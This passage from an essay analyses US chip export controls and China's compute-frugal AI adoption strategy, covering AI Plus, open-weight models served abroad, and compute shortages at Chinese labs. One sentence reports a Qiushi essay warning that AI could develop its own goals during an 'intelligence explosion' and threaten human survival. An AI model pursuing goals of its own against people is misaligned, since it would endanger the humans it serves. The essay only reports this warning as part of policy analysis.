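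The controls also have to keep working for as long as adoption continues, because a chip that the United States withheld in 2022 will be worth little by 2032. That would require several presidents and the allied countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment to maintain similar policies for decades. The United States has already changed direction twice, loosening the controls in 2025 and tightening them in late 2026.

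### Why the experiment is weak

There is no way to observe how Chinese companies would have done without export controls, so the seven-month gap between American and Chinese models could mean either that the controls achieved nothing or that Chinese companies would have caught up without them. Chinese companies also stockpiled chips and memory to prepare for the controls.

The rules have also changed faster than their effects can appear. Chinese models released in late 2026 partly reflect chips that companies bought in 2024 and 2025, when different rules applied. Enforcement varied too. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, criticised the Commerce Department for adding no Chinese companies to an export control list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.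 The controls could therefore have disappointing results because of weak enforcement, even if withholding chips would work.

The February 2027 deadline may be a slightly better test, because it will affect some Chinese companies more than others. ByteDance uses a very large cluster in South-East Asia, while other developers rely more on chips in China. If the companies that lose rented compute then raise prices, turn away users or release fewer models than the rest, that would be fairly good evidence that compute had been limiting them. But the companies also differ in other ways, and the recommender exemption could protect ByteDance, one of the companies with the most rented compute to lose.

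## China's strategy of wide deployment with less compute

China has roughly a tenth of the compute of the United States, but its government wants AI in nearly every part of the economy by 2030. The plan will test how widely a country can use AI without a lot of chips.

### "AI Plus" and the Five-Year Plan

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told every ministry and province to promote AI. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the policy behind the AI Plus programme, covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The policy sets a target of more than 70% for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

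Neither target sets a minimum level of use. The smart devices include phones, computers, cars and wearables, so people can help meet the target just by replacing an old phone. If everyone buys a new phone every four years and every new phone has AI features, about 75% of people will have those features after three years, whether or not they use them.

Other parts of AI Plus deal with the slower work of changing organisations. The State Council encourages companies to build AI into their structures and procedures, promises more tolerance of failed trials, and wants government purchasing to support AI. These measures address some of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But orders from Beijing can lead to waste. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) reports that local governments raced to build data centres with no realistic idea of local demand or power supply. The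 central government has since taken more control over where new ones go and is building a national network through which companies can use idle capacity.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, is its first since the United States restricted chip sales (DigiChina, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, 2026). In it, the government promises to carry out AI Plus in full and to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications" (EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). It wants AI used in product design, testing and production, and robots in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. Under a separate manufacturing policy, officials will select 1,000 companies as examples for others, and they want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose AI models (CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI +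 Manufacturing" Special Initiative*).

In the same plan, the government also promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, will study whether to build very large computing clusters, and wants researchers to explore "pathways towards general AI". So China is acting as if adoption matters a great deal, while also investing in frontier AI in case that does too.

### Kyle Chan's parallel races

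Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He described separate races to make models more efficient, to spread adoption and to put AI into physical machines, alongside a drive to make chips without foreign suppliers. He accepted that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

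Chinese developers rely heavily on mixture-of-experts models, in which only a small part of the network works on each token. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time, according to Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026). So it needs about 96% fewer calculations per token than a model of the same size that used all its parameters. But the chips still have to hold the whole model in memory. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so a company has to spread it across several chips. The design saves processing power more than memory, but high-bandwidth memory is what Huawei finds hardest to get.

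American companies use similar methods, so efficiency narrows the gap only if Chinese developers improve faster. Chan thinks they put more of their research into efficiency, largely out of necessity.

The race to deploy AI in physical machines suits China better. Chan reports that Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that carmakers are trying out humanoids on assembly lines. Local governments have helped set up centres where people operate robots to produce training data. Google's Waymo and Tesla still lead in self-driving technology, and American companies have some of the best AI models for robots, but they may struggle to match China's supply chain for motors, batteries and sensors. Five thousand robots are very few for a country with more than 100 million manufacturing workers, and the number built doesn't show how many do useful work.

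### Choice or scarcity

China's interest in applied AI predates its chip shortage. Chan traces the policy of using AI in industry and public services to a 2017 national plan, five years before the main American export controls. Osaji adds that the plan made open sharing one of its four basic principles. In 2026, the Chinese government also discouraged companies from buying H200 chips, which suggests it wasn't trying to catch up in compute as fast as possible.

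Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often talks to officials, presents the strategy as a deliberate choice. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he compares American developers to Daoists seeking immortality and Chinese ones to skilled craftsmen, who improve mines, ports and hospitals for paying customers. He wants China to win users in other countries as cheaply as possible, "even at a loss if necessary". These are Di's own views, and China has an obvious reason to present its limited use of compute as a wise choice, because it is short of chips.

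Other writers with official backing are more open about the shortage. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published by a Communist Party theory journal, Yang Jianlei (2026) admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. Yang argues that foreign pressure could free China from relying on large amounts of compute and electricity, and that the worldwide shift towards practical uses of AI favours Chinese industry.

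Chinese AI companies behave as if they want more compute and frontier models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors that he would like to spend the company's new funds within six months. *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (未尽研究, 2026) puts those funds at about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) from its first outside investors and a similar sum it was still raising. DeepSeek and Z.ai are building data centres that will use gigawatts of power, and ByteDance has considered models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Companies that had chosen adoption over the frontier would have little reason to do this.

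A shortage of money makes Chinese AI companies' shortage of chips worse. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together earn about $2 billion a year, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the reason is that anyone can run the Chinese companies' best models without paying for access. Giving models away may be a response to scarce compute, but it may also worsen the scarcity by leaving these companies with less money to buy compute.

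Recent official writing also complicates Chan's claim that Beijing isn't aiming for AGI. In June, Yang described AI as a tool of production with no mind of its own. In November, Qing Yuan (2026) warned in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, that AI might develop its own goals during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning in a shorter article eleven days later. This warning is inconsistent with seeing AI as just another factory tool. But the essay is about international regulation, and its warning about superintelligence doesn't show that Beijing plans to build it.

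China seems to emphasize adoption mostly by choice, though its models are probably so extremely frugal with compute mostly because compute is scarce. China also wants to protect its own chipmakers, for example by limiting purchases of H200 chips.

### Chinese models on American chips

Open weights let a Chinese company gain users abroad without supplying the chips. Zhou writes that Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 are all open-weight models. A company in Brazil can download one and run it on its own servers, or pay an American cloud company to run it, so Moonshot or DeepSeek needs no extra chips to serve that customer.

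American companies already do much of the work of serving Chinese models. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick found in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) that at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offered DeepSeek's latest model. Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, three American companies that run models for customers, also serve Chinese models on American chips, and Nvidia publishes tools to help companies do this. Because China is short of chips, it could hardly serve all these users itself.

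When Amazon runs a DeepSeek model for a Brazilian bank, the user isn't Chinese and DeepSeek may not be involved, so this differs from the remote access that the United States restricted in November 2026.

The money depends on who runs the model, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Who earns from the computing | Who earns from the model | What the US government could cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| American closed model on American chips | American companies | Its American developer | The model and future chips |
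| Chinese open model run by an American company | American companies | Often nobody, but sometimes its Chinese developer | Future chips and the American service, but not copies of the model |
| Chinese developer renting American chips abroad | The data centre's owner and the chipmaker | The Chinese developer | Future chips for the data centre |
| Chinese open model on Chinese chips | Chinese companies | Often nobody, but sometimes its Chinese developer | Very little |

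Moonshot can earn money in the second case, because a company that serves Kimi K3 and has more than $20 million in annual sales must negotiate terms with it. American providers may therefore pay a Chinese developer for the right to sell its model on American hardware.

Prices show how the gains could divide. Osaji reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 cost about $1.71 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for GPT-5.5. Suppose the Brazilian bank uses a billion tokens a month. If it chooses K2.6 from an American provider, it pays $1,710 instead of $11,250. The bank saves $9,540, OpenAI loses a sale, and the provider and its suppliers share the smaller sum, perhaps with Moonshot. But if the low price leads the bank to use 6.6 times as many tokens, it spends about as much as it would have on GPT-5.5, and most of the money goes to the companies that own and make the hardware. (This ignores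 any difference in quality between the models.)

Cheap Chinese models can hurt American developers while helping American chipmakers and cloud companies. Chips and models are complements, like cars and petrol, so when one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. If several countries' models become almost interchangeable, more of the profit should go to whoever owns the scarce hardware. A lead in compute would then still be worth a lot of money but would no longer stop Chinese models from spreading.

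Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick see this as a contradiction in American policy, because Washington wants to lead in both chips and models. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, had raised the same possibility in her 2025 introduction to Di's essay. China gains influence from the wide use of its models, but less than it would from supplying the whole system. A Chinese developer can't switch off copies that run on someone else's servers, and it usually can't see what users do with them.

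### What developers in Africa choose

Chinese open models also attract users who care little about the contest between China and the United States. Munga (2026) argues in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that African developers choose models for cost, ease of access and freedom to adapt them. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, developers have posted more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 83,000 from Google's models.

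Developers can easily reverse these choices. In Uganda, developers built Sunflower, a multilingual model, on Qwen 3, but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less compute to run and can work on phones. Developers can also train them to handle speech, which helps in places where many people can't read well. This is one project, but it shows that an American company can win users with small, efficient models. Munga concludes that African developers are choosing Chinese AI for what it offers rather than because it is Chinese.

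An early lead in downloads may not last through twenty years of adoption. A developer who has adapted Qwen for one project can try Gemma for the next, and China can't yet export enough chips to tie many customers to a complete Chinese package.

### Where low compute still binds

Open weights don't help a Chinese company that wants to serve customers itself. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers days after releasing Kimi K3. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company explained (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Users also complained that K3 was slower than the best American models. A sudden rush of customers can overwhelm any company, so on its own, this episode might have been a planning problem.

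DeepSeek's difficulties in November are harder to explain that way. From 15 November, its chatbot no longer let users resume long conversations after 72 hours without activity, and it read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file. In both cases, DeepSeek told users in the app that it lacked compute, according to 财新网's *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026). The limits came a day before the United States announced its rule on remote access, so DeepSeek can't have lost any chips to the rule by then. But DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and people tend to want more of a free service than a company can provide. Some users said they would pay for a subscription if DeepSeek lifted the limits.

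Long agent tasks use up capacity much faster than chat. *KIMI之殇* (01Founder, 2026) reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, some users who paid 199 yuan a month (about $28) said they had nearly reached their limit after a few complex jobs. Moonshot charged other companies 13 yuan per million tokens the model read and 68 yuan per million it wrote. At those prices, an agent that reads 3 million tokens and writes 100,000 while fixing a program would cost about 46 yuan, so a 199-yuan subscription would cover only four such jobs. Moonshot's real costs are probably lower, because an agent rereads much of the same text and the company can store the results of processing it.

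Chinese use is also deepening quickly. 01Founder puts the country's total at about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025. That is much faster than the yearly tripling that left the follower short of compute in the earlier illustration. But demand for chips has grown more slowly than the token count, because more efficient models need less compute per token.

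Small industrial systems need much less compute. A camera that checks welds, for example, can run a narrow model on a chip inside the factory and doesn't need a large model like Kimi K3. China could therefore make a lot of progress with AI in manufacturing even while its chatbots and office agents are short of compute.

Of all the ways a Chinese lab uses compute, research is the hardest for foreign providers to take over. An American cloud company will run a finished Chinese model for its own customers, but it won't run Moonshot's experiments unless Moonshot can rent the chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. If releases came a year apart and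 each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so its average lag behind the frontier would grow by about three months.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of the same report's anonymous sources blamed the delay partly on better American defences against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The effects of the two restrictions are hard to separate because Chinese developers use distillation to make up for a lack of compute. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the outputs of American models. Z.ai meanwhile released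 GLM-5.4, a much smaller model that it says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, Z.ai has kept improving its models even though the compute shortage has delayed its largest one.

### Early results and a large country

AI Plus was fifteen months old at the end of November 2026, and the Five-Year Plan was less than a year old. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so weak economic results so far would be little evidence against the strategy. Strong results would be more surprising, but almost nobody has measured the economic effects except through surveys of executives. It is also too early to tell whether AI Plus is reducing the "diffusion deficit" that Ding described.

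Comparing Chinese provinces could be more informative than comparing China with the United States, because all provinces face the same export controls. If factories that adopted AI early became more productive than similar factories elsewhere in China, that would be fairly good evidence that adoption raises productivity even when chips are scarce. Researchers would have to adjust for wealth and management quality, because richer provinces and better-run firms usually adopt first. Such a study couldn't show how much more those factories would have gained with American levels of compute.

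China is also unlike most countries that are short of compute. It has the world's second-largest supply, far more electricity than the United States and a huge manufacturing industry that can use AI. It can afford to keep several developers near the frontier. A country without these advantages, such as Uganda, can use the models those developers make but can't copy China's strategy.
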